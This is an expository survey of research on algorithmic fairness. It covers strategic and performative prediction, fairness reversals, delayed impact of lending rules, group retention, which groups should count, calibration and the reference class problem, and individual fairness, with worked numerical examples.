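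In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) look for a hiring policy that equalises base rates, error rates, predictive values and selection rates between groups once workers have responded to it. They first show that this can be impossible when a firm pays everyone the same wage and can choose only a cut-off score for each group. If the interview is equally informative about both groups, equal error rates require the same cut-off, and a group that starts with fewer skills or finds training harder will stay behind. In a version based on Coate and Loury's model, where training is harder for one group, a policy can equalise all four measures only if nobody trains.

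A firm has more freedom if it judges several skills, some of which workers can improve. Somerstep and colleagues show that it can then equalise all the results by weighting the skills differently in each group. Suppose that improving skills costs group B twice as much. The firm must give B twice as much reward for improvements that raise productivity, so that both groups improve equally. It must then give B's fixed skills half as much weight, which makes the error rates equal again without affecting anyone's behaviour.

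This solution keeps wages equal, so it does not need unequal stakes. Somerstep and colleagues present it as a way to remove past inequality while treating both groups fairly. But two applicants with identical interview results can have different chances of being hired, depending on their group. The inequality is now in how the firm makes its decisions instead of in their consequences, and a firm that may not use group membership in hiring could not adopt this solution.

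Their proof covers groups that differ in either starting skills or the cost of improvement, but not both. In a simulation with both differences, their algorithm came close to equal results on the training data but left some gaps on new data. The algorithm also assumes that the firm knows how workers will respond to any policy.

### Where the model does not apply

Penn and Patty's model assumes that people choose their behaviour before the institution judges them, and that they anticipate the rule it will use. This suits tax compliance, regulation and eligibility for benefits, but not outcomes that are already fixed, such as past crimes and medical diagnoses. Changing the benefits or penalties attached to a genetic test result cannot change how many people have Tay-Sachs disease, so the conflict between the criteria remains. The conflict also remains if people change only the information the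 rule uses and not their true outcomes, for example by paying off a credit card just before applying for a loan.

The model also assumes that everyone in a group values the decision equally and wants a favourable one whether or not it is correct. Penn and Patty expect their method to work for many other preferences, as long as people's incentives still depend on the two error rates.

In practice, the institution would also need to know the distribution of costs in each group. Suppose it sets stakes of 3 for group B because it believes the average cost is 1, but the true average is 1.5. Only 50% of B would comply instead of 69%, and the predictive value would be 75% instead of 87%. A tax office that audits only a few returns might not notice the difference.

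## Does a fair rule stay fair after people react to it?

People can respond to a rule by changing only the information it uses, as when a borrower pays off a credit card to raise her score. A rule that met a fairness criterion on the old scores may then fail it on the new ones, even if nobody's group or true outcome has changed.

Strategic classification is the study of this situation. An institution publishes a rule, and people who know the rule alter their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, write the net benefit to someone in group g who has features x and presents features z as:

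h(z) − c_g(x, z)

Here h(z) is 1 if the rule approves someone with features z and 0 otherwise. The cost c_g can differ between groups and is measured as a fraction of what approval is worth. People the rule would refuse therefore change their features only if doing so gets them approved and costs less than approval is worth.

Performative prediction is a broader concept that covers every case in which using a model changes the data it is meant to predict, whether or not anyone is trying to game it. For example, if a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the fastest road, that road may stop being the fastest.

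### Stable models and best models

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the field, which began with a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Let D(θ) be the data that appear once an institution uses model θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average loss on data D. The performative risk is the model's loss on the data it produces itself:

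PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is stable if no other model does better on the data that the stable model produces. A model is performatively optimal, or best, if no other model has a lower performative risk. In symbols, for every alternative θ:

Stable: Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

Best: Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ))

A rule's fairness can change greatly once people react to it. Suppose a lender charges more interest when its model predicts more defaults, and the extra interest causes more defaults, so that a predicted default rate of θ leads to an actual rate of 10% plus half of θ.

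| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (stable) | 20% | 0.16 |
| 0% (best) | 10% | 0.10 |

The 20% prediction is stable because 20% of borrowers default when the lender uses it. The best model predicts that nobody will default, so the lender charges less and 10% default. Only the stable model is calibrated, so a calibration test would favour it even though it leads to twice as many defaults.

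A stable model is easier to find than the best model. A lender that starts by predicting no defaults and retrains on each new set of records will predict a default rate of 10%, then 15%, then 17.5%, approaching the stable prediction of 20%. To find the best model, the lender would need to know how borrowers would respond to every model it might use.

Retraining reaches a stable model if ε × β / γ is below 1, where ε is how far the data move when the model changes, β is how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data, and γ is how sharply the loss curves. In the lending example the product is 0.5 × 2 / 2 = 0.5, so each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable model.

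The guarantee assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcomes. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give an example where it sees repayment only for the loans it granted. Every applicant would repay, but the lender has approved only the 10% who share some characteristic. Retraining on the approved loans then puts as much weight as possible on that characteristic, whereas complete records would lead the lender to ignore it. This happens even if applicants do not respond to the model. Their remedy assumes the worst about refused applicants, within known limits on their chance of repaying. In a simulated lending test, it did nearly as well as retraining with complete records.

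For further reading, they recommend surveys by Kehrenberg and colleagues (February 2026) and by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner. A 2025 survey by Gohar and colleagues covers long-term fairness.

### Unequal costs under a single cut-off

A rule that ignores group membership can still favour the group whose members can respond to it more cheaply. Suppose people with a true credit score of 600 or more would repay a loan and others would not. True scores are evenly spread between 500 and 700 in both groups. A loan is worth $1,000 to everyone. Raising a score by one point costs $20 in group A and $50 in group B, perhaps because people in A have savings they can use to pay off their credit cards. People in A will therefore raise their scores by up to 50 points, and people in B by up to 20.

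| Cut-off for everyone | Lowest true score approved in A | Lowest true score approved in B | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 570 | 600 | 15% wrongly approved | None |
| 635 | 585 | 615 | 7.5% wrongly approved | 7.5% wrongly refused |
| 650 | 600 | 630 | None | 15% wrongly refused |

If A is the larger group, the most accurate single cut-off is 650, and the lender's only mistakes are refusing people in B who would have repaid. With separate cut-offs of 650 for A and 620 for B, the lender would make no mistakes, but US lenders are not allowed to treat groups differently in this way.

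Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) studied a disadvantaged group whose costs are always higher and, according to Diana and colleagues, showed that the most accurate rules can wrongly accept people from the advantaged group and wrongly reject people from the disadvantaged one, as the cut-off of 635 does.

Milli and colleagues (2019) define the social burden of a rule as what qualified people must spend to get approved. Someone with a true score of 610 has to spend $200 in A and $500 in B to reach a cut-off of 620. Reaching 650 would take $800 in A and $2,000 in B, which is more than the loan is worth. Diana and colleagues summarise the general result as a trade-off in which making the rule more robust to manipulation widens the gap in social burden.

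### How a group-fair classifier can become the less fair one

Training a classifier to be fair does not reliably prevent such problems. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, compare an ordinary classifier, trained only for accuracy, with a group-fair one. Let U be the gap between two groups in selection rate, TPR or FPR. The group-fair classifier maximises:

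(1 − α) × accuracy − α × U

The weight α sets how much fairness matters. Estornell and colleagues define a fairness reversal as a case where, after people respond, the group-fair classifier has at least as large a gap as the ordinary one.

Suppose the table gives the share of each group with a true score at or above each level.

| | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
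| Group B | 90% | 75% | 40% | 20% |
| Gap | 5 points | 15 points | 30 points | 10 points |

The ordinary classifier uses a cut-off of 60, which gives a gap of 30 percentage points in selection rates. The group-fair classifier raises the cut-off to 70, which reduces the gap to 10. If everyone can then raise their score by 10 points, the ordinary classifier selects people with true scores of 50 or more, and its gap falls to 15. The group-fair classifier selects people with true scores of 60 or more, and its gap rises to 30.

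The reversal happens because the group-fair classifier became more selective. It narrowed the gap mainly by rejecting people in A who scored between 60 and 70, and these people are now close enough to the cut-off to get back above it. A more inclusive classifier, with a cut-off of 50, would instead have had a gap of 15 points before people responded and 5 afterwards.

Estornell and colleagues prove that if a group-fair classifier approves only some of the people whom the ordinary one approves, and nobody else, some amount of spending on manipulation causes a reversal. When classifiers use a single score, and the gap between groups and the error rate each have only one turning point as the cut-off rises, a reversal occurs only if the group-fair cut-off is the higher one. Training tends to produce a more selective classifier when the advantaged group is over-represented just above the ordinary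 cut-off, because refusing people there then narrows the gap with the least loss of accuracy. A more selective group-fair classifier is also harder to manipulate, so for some amounts of spending it becomes more accurate than the ordinary one.

They tested this on five benchmark datasets on income, community crime, law students' bar exams, school mathematics grades and credit. They combined four kinds of ordinary classifier with three methods of fair training, and calculated how people would change their features in response. Reversals were common but not universal, and often held over a wide range of effort. For three classifiers with two features each, they report the share of each group selected before anyone changes their features.

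| Dataset and groups | Ordinary classifier | Group-fair classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Income: men and women | 63% and 45% (gap 18 points) | 42% and 39% (gap 3 points) |
| Community crime: white and non-white | 84% and 26% (gap 58 points) | 62% and 23% (gap 39 points) |
| Law school: white and non-white | 64% and 35% (gap 29 points) | 62% and 51% (gap 11 points) |

On the income data, the group-fair classifier selected fewer men and women, and it became the less fair of the two classifiers at some levels of spending. On the law school data, it closed most of the gap by selecting more non-white students, and it stayed fairer over a broad range of spending levels.

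The result depends on both the features and the dataset. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used more features and found that reversals were common on the law school data. They were infrequent on the COMPAS data, partly because the features that best predicted reoffending were less closely related to race.

These experiments assume that people know the rule, respond in the best possible way and all have the same budget. With a large enough budget, everyone can pass either classifier, and the gap disappears. The crime dataset describes whole communities, which cannot adjust their features as a loan applicant can.

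### Fair in training, unfair in use

A model can also stop being fair because it works as intended. Some US school districts predict which students will fail to graduate so they can help them. Suppose a model flags 80% of the students who would drop out and 20% of those who would graduate, in both groups, so it satisfies error-rate balance on the training data. When the model is used, every flagged student gets help, and half of the flagged students who would have dropped out graduate instead.

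| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would drop out without help | 500 | 200 |
| Drop out after help | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged among those who drop out | 200 of 300 (67%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| Flagged among those who graduate | 300 of 700 (43%) | 240 of 880 (27%) |

The help works equally well in both groups, but the false positive rates, which were both 20%, are now 43% in group A and 27% in group B. Most of group A's false positives are now students whom the help kept in school. Group A has more of them because more of its students would have dropped out without help.

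*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) argues that fairness measures based on observed outcomes are unstable when a model changes those outcomes. In the school example, the model still treats the groups equally if the auditor compares students by what would have happened without help. But nobody can observe this once the help has begun, so the auditor would have to estimate it.

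### Delayed impact

Equal rates can also harm people later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores. If ρ(x) is the chance that someone with score x repays, c₊ the points gained by repaying and c₋ the (negative) change after a default, the expected change from a loan is:

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

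A group's average score changes by the sum of Δ(x) over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. People the bank refuses keep their scores.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if the chance is above 80%. In group A, 90% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 50% chance. In group B, 20% of people have a 90% chance, 30% have a 70% chance and 50% have a 50% chance.

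| Bank's policy | Lending rate in B | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 20% | +10.5 |
| Demographic parity, with A up to three times as large as B | 50% | +12.75 |
| Demographic parity, with A more than three times as large as B | 90% | −2.25 |

In the second row, A is larger than B. Parity then helps B, because the bank lends to people with a 70% chance of repaying, who usually gain from a loan. But if B is a small minority, the bank loses less money by giving B too many loans than by refusing good borrowers in A. So it lends to 90% of both groups, and many of the extra borrowers in B default.

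Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In their model, a bank that maximises profit without either constraint never lowers the average, because they assume that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score. Neither criterion is always safer for borrowers. If group B's scores are distributed like group A's but shifted lower, equal opportunity leads to fewer loans in B than demographic parity does and avoids some of the harm. But if scores within B are very unequal, equal opportunity can make the bank lend to fewer people in B than it would without any constraint.

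Fairness criteria are more likely to help when the bank underestimates B's scores, because the bank starts by lending too little. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with real credit scores from 2003, which Hardt and colleagues had used, but they assumed how the scores would change after repayment or default.

Changes over time can also favour fairness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) start from the same kind of model and ask when a fairer policy ends up better for the bank too. A bank with a cut-off at its break-even point loses almost nothing by lending to people just below it. If those people repay, their scores rise and they become more profitable customers next time.

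They simulated 500,000 applicants from the same credit data, comparing Black and white people. They assumed that a default costs the bank five times what a repaid loan earns, that defaulting lowers a credit score by 150 points and that a refusal lowers it by 50. They judged fairness by the refusal rate of the worse-off group, so the bank could not improve it by refusing more white applicants. The bank's most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. When repayment raised scores by 37.5, 75 or 150 points, the cut-off could fall to about 620, 580 or 550. For every smaller reduction, some larger one was better for either the bank or Black applicants and no worse for the other.

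The result changed when fairness was defined as a small gap between the groups' refusal rates. The bank could then narrow the gap by refusing more white applicants, who are the majority, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. The result also depends on how loss is measured. In a test where repayment did not raise scores, lending more to Black applicants made the bank's decisions more accurate even as these applicants' average chance of repaying fell. Defaults had lowered their scores, so refusing them was more often the correct decision. An auditor who saw only the gain in accuracy would have taken this harm for an improvement.

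### When people leave

People can respond to poor treatment by leaving. Suppose 100 people from each group join a service every period, and the share of each group that leaves equals the service's error rate for that group. If N(t) is a group's size and e its error rate:

N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 − e) + 100

A group's size settles when departures equal arrivals, which happens when N × e = 100. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 1,000 members and one with a 20% error rate at 500. If both groups start empty, they have 651 and 446 members after ten periods, so an audit at that point would find a difference of 205 members instead of the eventual 500.

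Now suppose the provider retrains its model to minimise the average error over current users. A single setting of the model has to serve both groups, each group has its own ideal setting, and its extra errors grow with the square of the distance from that ideal. The best compromise then lies closer to the larger group's ideal. Suppose this gives error rates of:

A: 5% + 20% × (B's share of users)²

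B: 15% + 20% × (A's share of users)²

With equal numbers of users, the error rates are 10% and 20%. The provider retrains each time the groups' sizes have settled.

| Model | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Size of A | Size of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0% | 20.0% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Second | 7.2% | 23.9% | 1,385 | 419 |
| Third | 6.1% | 26.8% | 1,645 | 373 |
| After many rounds | 5.5% | 29.1% | 1,817 | 343 |

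Retraining increases A from twice B's size to more than five times B's size, although the same number of people from each group still join every period. The final model is stable, so the provider has no reason to change it.

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues study this kind of feedback in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. They assume that both groups grow at first, in proportion to their arrivals, and that a group's retention rises with its share of users. They prove that if one group starts with a lower retention rate, its share falls in every later period, and it may almost disappear.

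Zhang and colleagues show that the decline can still happen under common fairness criteria such as demographic parity and equal opportunity, because these may equalise something other than what makes people leave. If loan applicants leave after a refusal, a rule with equal error rates can still drive out the group it refuses more often. If users of speech recognition leave because it misunderstands them, the provider should equalise error rates rather than selection rates.

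In the example, the provider could choose the setting that gives both groups an error rate of 16.25%. Each group would then settle at 615 members. Compared with the result of many rounds of retraining, B would have 272 more members and A would have 1,202 fewer, so the provider would lose almost half its users by keeping the groups equal.

### What the repairs need to know

Nearly all the evidence on these effects comes from theorems and simulations. Estornell et al., Liu et al. and Valdrighi et al. began with real data but calculated people's responses from assumptions about costs or score changes, without observing people react to a rule in use. The proposed repairs rely on the same kind of assumption and can fail if it is wrong.

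Minimax fairness makes the highest group error rate as low as possible. Diana and colleagues apply it to the errors that remain after people respond. In the example with unequal costs, the minimax cut-off is 635, which gives both groups an error rate of 7.5%. If A makes up 80% of applicants, this cut-off raises the overall error rate from 3% to 7.5%. All of A's errors are undeserved loans and all of B's are undeserved refusals, so the rule satisfies minimax fairness but fails error-rate balance.

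The institution must know how easily each group can change its features. If the bank believed that people in B could raise their scores by 40 points when they could raise them by only 20, it would set the cut-off at 645 and expect an error rate of 2.5% in each group. The actual rates would be 2.5% in A and 12.5% in B.

The method also assumes that groups do not overlap and that nobody can change group. The running time of one of Diana and colleagues' algorithms grows exponentially with the number of groups, so it would be impractical for thousands of combinations of race, sex and age. Others are faster but choose the classifier at random, and the institution has to announce which one it drew before people respond. In tests on real data with simulated responses, where groups had different budgets, their approach gave fairer results than methods that ignored responses.

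For lending, Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the comparison between groups and choosing the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score most, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the delayed impact example, the bank would lend to 50% of B if the limit allowed it. This method requires a good estimate of how loans affect scores. If repaying raised a score by 37.5 points instead of 75, lending to 50% of B would lower the group's average score by 1.9 points.

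In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) look for one fixed policy that eventually leads to a fair state. They model credit scores as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to a new score depends only on the current one. Suppose scores are either high or low. If a share u of low scorers move up each year and a share d of high scorers move down, the share with high scores settles at u / (u + d), regardless of where it started.

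With u at 30% and d at 10% in group A, 75% of its members end up with high scores. If u is only 10% in group B, with the same d, 50% of its members do. Suppose that lending to more low scorers in B would raise its u to 30%. B would then also reach 75% in the long run, and if it started at 20%, it would be at 71% after five years. A one-off subsidy could raise scores in the meantime without changing the long-run share. Rateike and colleagues also distinguish measures that change the long-run outcome from those that change how a group gets there.

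A fixed policy avoids the delays of learning by trial and error, since a loan can take up to 30 years to repay. It also gives people with the same features the same chance of approval from one year to the next. But the institution has to estimate the chances of moving between scores from past records, and those chances must not change afterwards. If u in B were 20%, only 67% of the group would end up with high scores. The method also assumes that people stay in their group. Rateike and colleagues tested the method in simulated populations that started from real data.

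The alternative is to adjust the rule as results come in. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu) models isolated communities that differ only in the share of people qualified at the start. People in them copy neighbours who seem to be doing well. If a bank keeps retraining a single cut-off on the whole population, the gap in qualification rates can last forever. In the simulations, a policy that set a different cut-off for each group in response to the current gap closed the gap permanently. This policy requires continually measuring each group's qualification rate. It also breaks error-rate balance while the gap is closing, because equally qualified people face different cut-offs in different groups.

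## Which groups should count, and can fairness be defined without them?

A bank that wants equal error rates, or a separate cut-off for each group, must first decide which groups to compare. It might start with race and sex, then add age or people who rent their homes. Its choice of groups can determine whether its rule passes the fairness test. The people a rule misjudges always form a mistreated group, but the bank cannot know who they are until it sees the outcomes. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, show that the bank could identify another mistreated group in advance, using only the facts its rule relies on.

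### Every imperfect rule is unfair to some group

Cangiotti and Loi write about criminal trials, but their argument applies to any yes-or-no decision. They use "merit" to mean whatever justifies treating people differently, such as innocence in a trial, and call every other feature morally arbitrary. A procedure is group-fair if equally deserving people have the same chance of each result, whatever their arbitrary features. This is error-rate balance with true merit in place of the recorded outcome.

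Suppose that applicants deserve a loan if they would repay it. The argument then has four steps:

1. The bank's rule is deterministic, so the same facts always lead to the same decision. Some condition X, such as an estimated chance of repaying above 60%, therefore holds for exactly the people who get loans.
2. The rule makes mistakes, so X does not match merit.
3. X is therefore a morally arbitrary feature, and it divides applicants into two groups.
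4. Among equally deserving people, those who meet X always get a loan and the others never do. The rule is unfair to the second group.

Suppose the bank lends to 80% of the people who would repay in both group A and group B.

| People who would repay | Got a loan | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| Group B | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Above the cut-off | 560 of 560 | 100% |
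| Below the cut-off | 0 of 140 | 0% |

A rule can avoid this result only by never making a mistake, giving everyone the same decision, or using a lottery that ignores the evidence. If the bank used the evidence to set the odds, lending to 90% of people above the cut-off and 10% of those below it, the gap would still be 80 points. Tossing a coin for every applicant is fair to every group, but it gives people who would default the same chance of a loan as people who would repay.

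One objection is that the cut-off is not arbitrary, because people above it are more likely to repay. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex might also be correlated with the right decision, and most people would still think it unfair to decide by sex. The objection also does not cover accidental influences, because X includes everything that affects a verdict, even the temperature of the courtroom, which has nothing to do with guilt.

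The reply shows that correlation with merit is not enough to justify a criterion, but sex and a credit estimate differ in other ways. An applicant just below the cut-off can often improve her estimate, and another bank with different data may accept her. A woman refused because of her sex may be refused for the same reason by other lenders, employers and landlords. The 140 good applicants below the cut-off can all complain that the bank misjudged them. If nearly all of them are women, they can also complain about how the bank treats women.

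This answer relies on facts about society that are not part of a theory of who deserves a loan. Cangiotti and Loi reach a similar conclusion. They prefer to look for a separate account of which groups matter rather than give up group fairness and only minimise wrong decisions.

### Groups that cause disadvantage and groups the law names

Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, propose comparing groups whose defining features are plausible causes of inequality in the outcome or the prediction. Race qualifies in a racist society and sex in a sexist one, and so do combinations of the two. The cause can be indirect. This approach doesn't require a full causal model, unlike counterfactual fairness, under which a person must receive the same decision they would have received as a member of another group.

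The causal test is meant to stop institutions from assembling arbitrary groups that happen to have equal rates. Hertweck and colleagues admit the test cannot guarantee that group membership fully explains a gap. They offer it as a practical solution and call its benefits an empirical conjecture.

On its own, the test admits too many groups. Low income is a plausible cause of default, so people with low incomes would count. Meeting condition X is the direct cause of getting a loan, so Cangiotti and Loi's two groups seem to count as well. Baumann avoids this by starting with socially salient groups, such as those defined by gender or race, and expecting them to have some causal influence. Hertweck and colleagues leave the final choice to the people affected and to political priorities. Both versions depend heavily on a judgement about society.

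Legislatures have already judged which groups should count. A legal list is public and binds every lender before anyone sees the results of an audit. But the lists differ between fields of law, for example between US credit law and employment law.

Algorithms can also harm groups that no law names. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical group that has to pay a €1,000 deposit, although its members match the country's average on every protected characteristic. The paper argues that the deposit could still be unfair, or at least controversial, but not that all such treatment is. A court would need a further test to decide which of these groups to protect, because protecting every group that an algorithm disadvantages would make every imperfect rule unlawful.

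### Is sex a trait that can be separated from everything else?

The causal answer treats sex or race as a characteristic of a person that affects things such as income and education. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this misunderstands what a group is.

A 1970s study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley found that the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished when men and women were compared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

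The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses this case with a causal diagram. One arrow runs from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third, representing intentional discrimination, directly from sex to admission. To measure this discrimination, an analyst imagines that everyone applies to the mathematics department and then changes only the sex on the application forms. This assumes that each arrow is a separate mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. Pearl's followers call this assumption modularity.

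Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for social groups, using Catholicism as an example. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the Pope's infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, not causes or effects of being Catholic, just as two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom make up a water molecule without causing it. If all Catholics started going to synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass, modularity would imply that Catholicism kept its present meaning and all its other effects.

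In the same way, the idea that mathematics is a male subject is part of what sex means in our society, but the diagram assumes that sex would be the same thing without such patterns. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, comparing men and women who applied to the same department does not isolate the admissions office's attitude to sex. Comparing Black and white borrowers with the same income, job and neighbourhood has the same problem, because holding these equal may remove part of what race is.

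One proposal is to draw diagrams showing which practices, beliefs and relations make up a group. People could then debate which decisions wrongly act on what it means to belong to that group.

Comparisons still have some use despite this objection. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an analyst can change a single feature of one person and observe the decision. If a university rejected an application only when the form said "female", the applicant would have good reason to complain. They dispute the claim that such a test isolates the effect of sex from its social meaning. However, their alternative gives an auditor no figure to report, and people will disagree about what makes up a group.

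Race and sex would usually count under all three answers, which differ more about which gaps matter. Pearl looks for intentional discrimination in the gap that remains within departments. For Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, the reasons women apply to the more crowded departments also matter.

### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) tests the criteria themselves with a deliberately irrelevant grouping. He imagines giving people coins that land heads with different probabilities, then sending the people at random to two rooms. Each coin has its probability printed on it. An algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. In the table, the coins land heads at exactly the rates printed on them.

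| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

In Hedden's example, an algorithm predicts as well as possible and ignores which room a person is in. It still fails demographic parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity, although both rooms have the same base rate. Its results differ between rooms because room A has clearer cases, with probabilities further from 50%. Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness.

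The algorithm does satisfy calibration within groups, since a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. Hedden therefore thinks calibration may be a requirement of fairness. Without it, the same score would support different conclusions about people in different groups, which seems to amount to treating them differently because of their group membership. Hedden does not think calibration is sufficient for fairness, and accepts that failing the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness.

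Hertweck and colleagues respond that room membership has no causal influence by construction. The example shows that unequal rates between irrelevant groups can be harmless, which supports restricting the criteria to relevant groups. Hedden would reply that a single fair algorithm that fails a criterion shows the criterion is not necessary. This is correct for a criterion that applies to all groups, but it does not settle whether a criterion limited to groups such as racial groups is necessary.

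*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They distinguish predictions based on a person's own data from those based on data about similar people. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a bank estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from how other borrowers behaved. An applicant can therefore lose a loan because of what others did, so fairness may require more of credit scores than of predictions about coins.

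### Which group gives a person's true risk?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration does not guarantee what Hedden and others value in it, because everybody belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives everyone in the table a risk score of 8 out of 10. Each cell contains the same number of people and shows how many of them have the predicted outcome.

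| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, because the average is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It is also calibrated for each combination of race and age. But it is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

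Emily is white, female and 20. Her risk is 80% if we classify her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as a white woman of 20. Another fact about her, such as a disability, could change the figure again. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't determine which one is that person's probability.

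Calibration by race therefore does not ensure that a score of 8 means the same thing for Emily as for a Black man of 35, unless race captures all the relevant information about everyone. Calibration within every possible group would solve the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve that. Multicalibration helps only to the extent that its collection of groups includes the right one for each person. Anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up the outcome's frequency in that group and would not need calibration as a safeguard.

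Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, would limit the requirement to groups of social and historical significance. In Eva's example, a score of 5% goes to young drivers whose real risk is 3.75% and to old drivers whose real risk is 2.5%. This is unfair to the old drivers because it overstates their risk by more, but at a score of 10% the error favours them. Eva counts the algorithm as fair because the errors cancel out for age groups, which are significant, and combinations of age and credit score are not. Hu replies that this does little for an old driver with good credit, whose risk is still overstated, because the offsetting error benefits someone else.

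Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration determines what an individual's score means, but it does not rule out other uses of calibration. It is still useful to know if a bank's scores overstate default risk for Black applicants as a whole but not for white applicants, and Hu accepts that calibration might serve as a diagnostic tool in this way.

### Fairness for every grouping at once

A designer could try to be fair under any grouping instead of choosing groups. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies this approach for software that sharpens blurred photographs. One program, PULSE, turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Some mistakes are unavoidable because blurring destroys information.

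Jalal and colleagues first consider a criterion based on demographic parity. Let x be the original person, x̂ the reconstructed one and c a group. The share of people who stay in their own group must be the same for every group:

P(x̂ in c | x in c) = the same value for every c

They prove that a method that ever confuses South Asian and East Asian people cannot satisfy this criterion both for white and Asian people and for white, South Asian and East Asian people. Suppose the software reconstructs 80% of each group correctly, but turns 10% of South Asians into East Asians and 10% of East Asians into South Asians. These errors still produce an Asian face, so the rate for Asians as a whole is 90%, while the rate for white people is 80%. Lowering the rates for the two Asian groups would equalise the broad groups but break equality among the three. The same argument applies to any two people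 whom the software might confuse, because groups can always be defined to separate or combine them. Only perfect reconstruction can satisfy the criterion for every grouping.

The theorem does not rule out equal lending rates for every group on a list. A loan is the favourable result for everyone, whereas in the theorem each group has a different correct result. A bank that lends at the same rate to South Asian, East Asian and white applicants therefore also lends at that rate to Asian applicants as a whole.

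Another criterion can hold for every grouping. If y is the blurred image, it requires for every c:

P(x̂ in c | y) = P(x in c | y)

If two-thirds of the originals that could have produced a certain blur were dogs and one-third were cats, the software must output a dog two-thirds of the time and a cat one-third, even though the most accurate method would always output a dog. Jalal and colleagues prove that the only method that meets this requirement for all groupings is to pick a possible original at random according to its probability given the blur. The designer does not need to know the groups.

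Jalal and colleagues tested this on images of 125 cats and 500 dogs, reduced to four by four pixels. Their method turned 94 cats into dogs and 110 dogs into cats. The number of errors was similar for both animals, but the error rate was 75% for cats and 22% for dogs. They acknowledge that, with two groups, the minority will always have the higher error rate. PULSE turned 110 cats into dogs and 25 dogs into cats, so their method made about 50% more mistakes overall. They leave open whether classification has a similar criterion.

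### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define fairness by comparing individuals. Let M(x) be the chances of each decision for person x, d(x, y) a measure of how much two people differ for the task at hand, and D the distance between their chances. For every two people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

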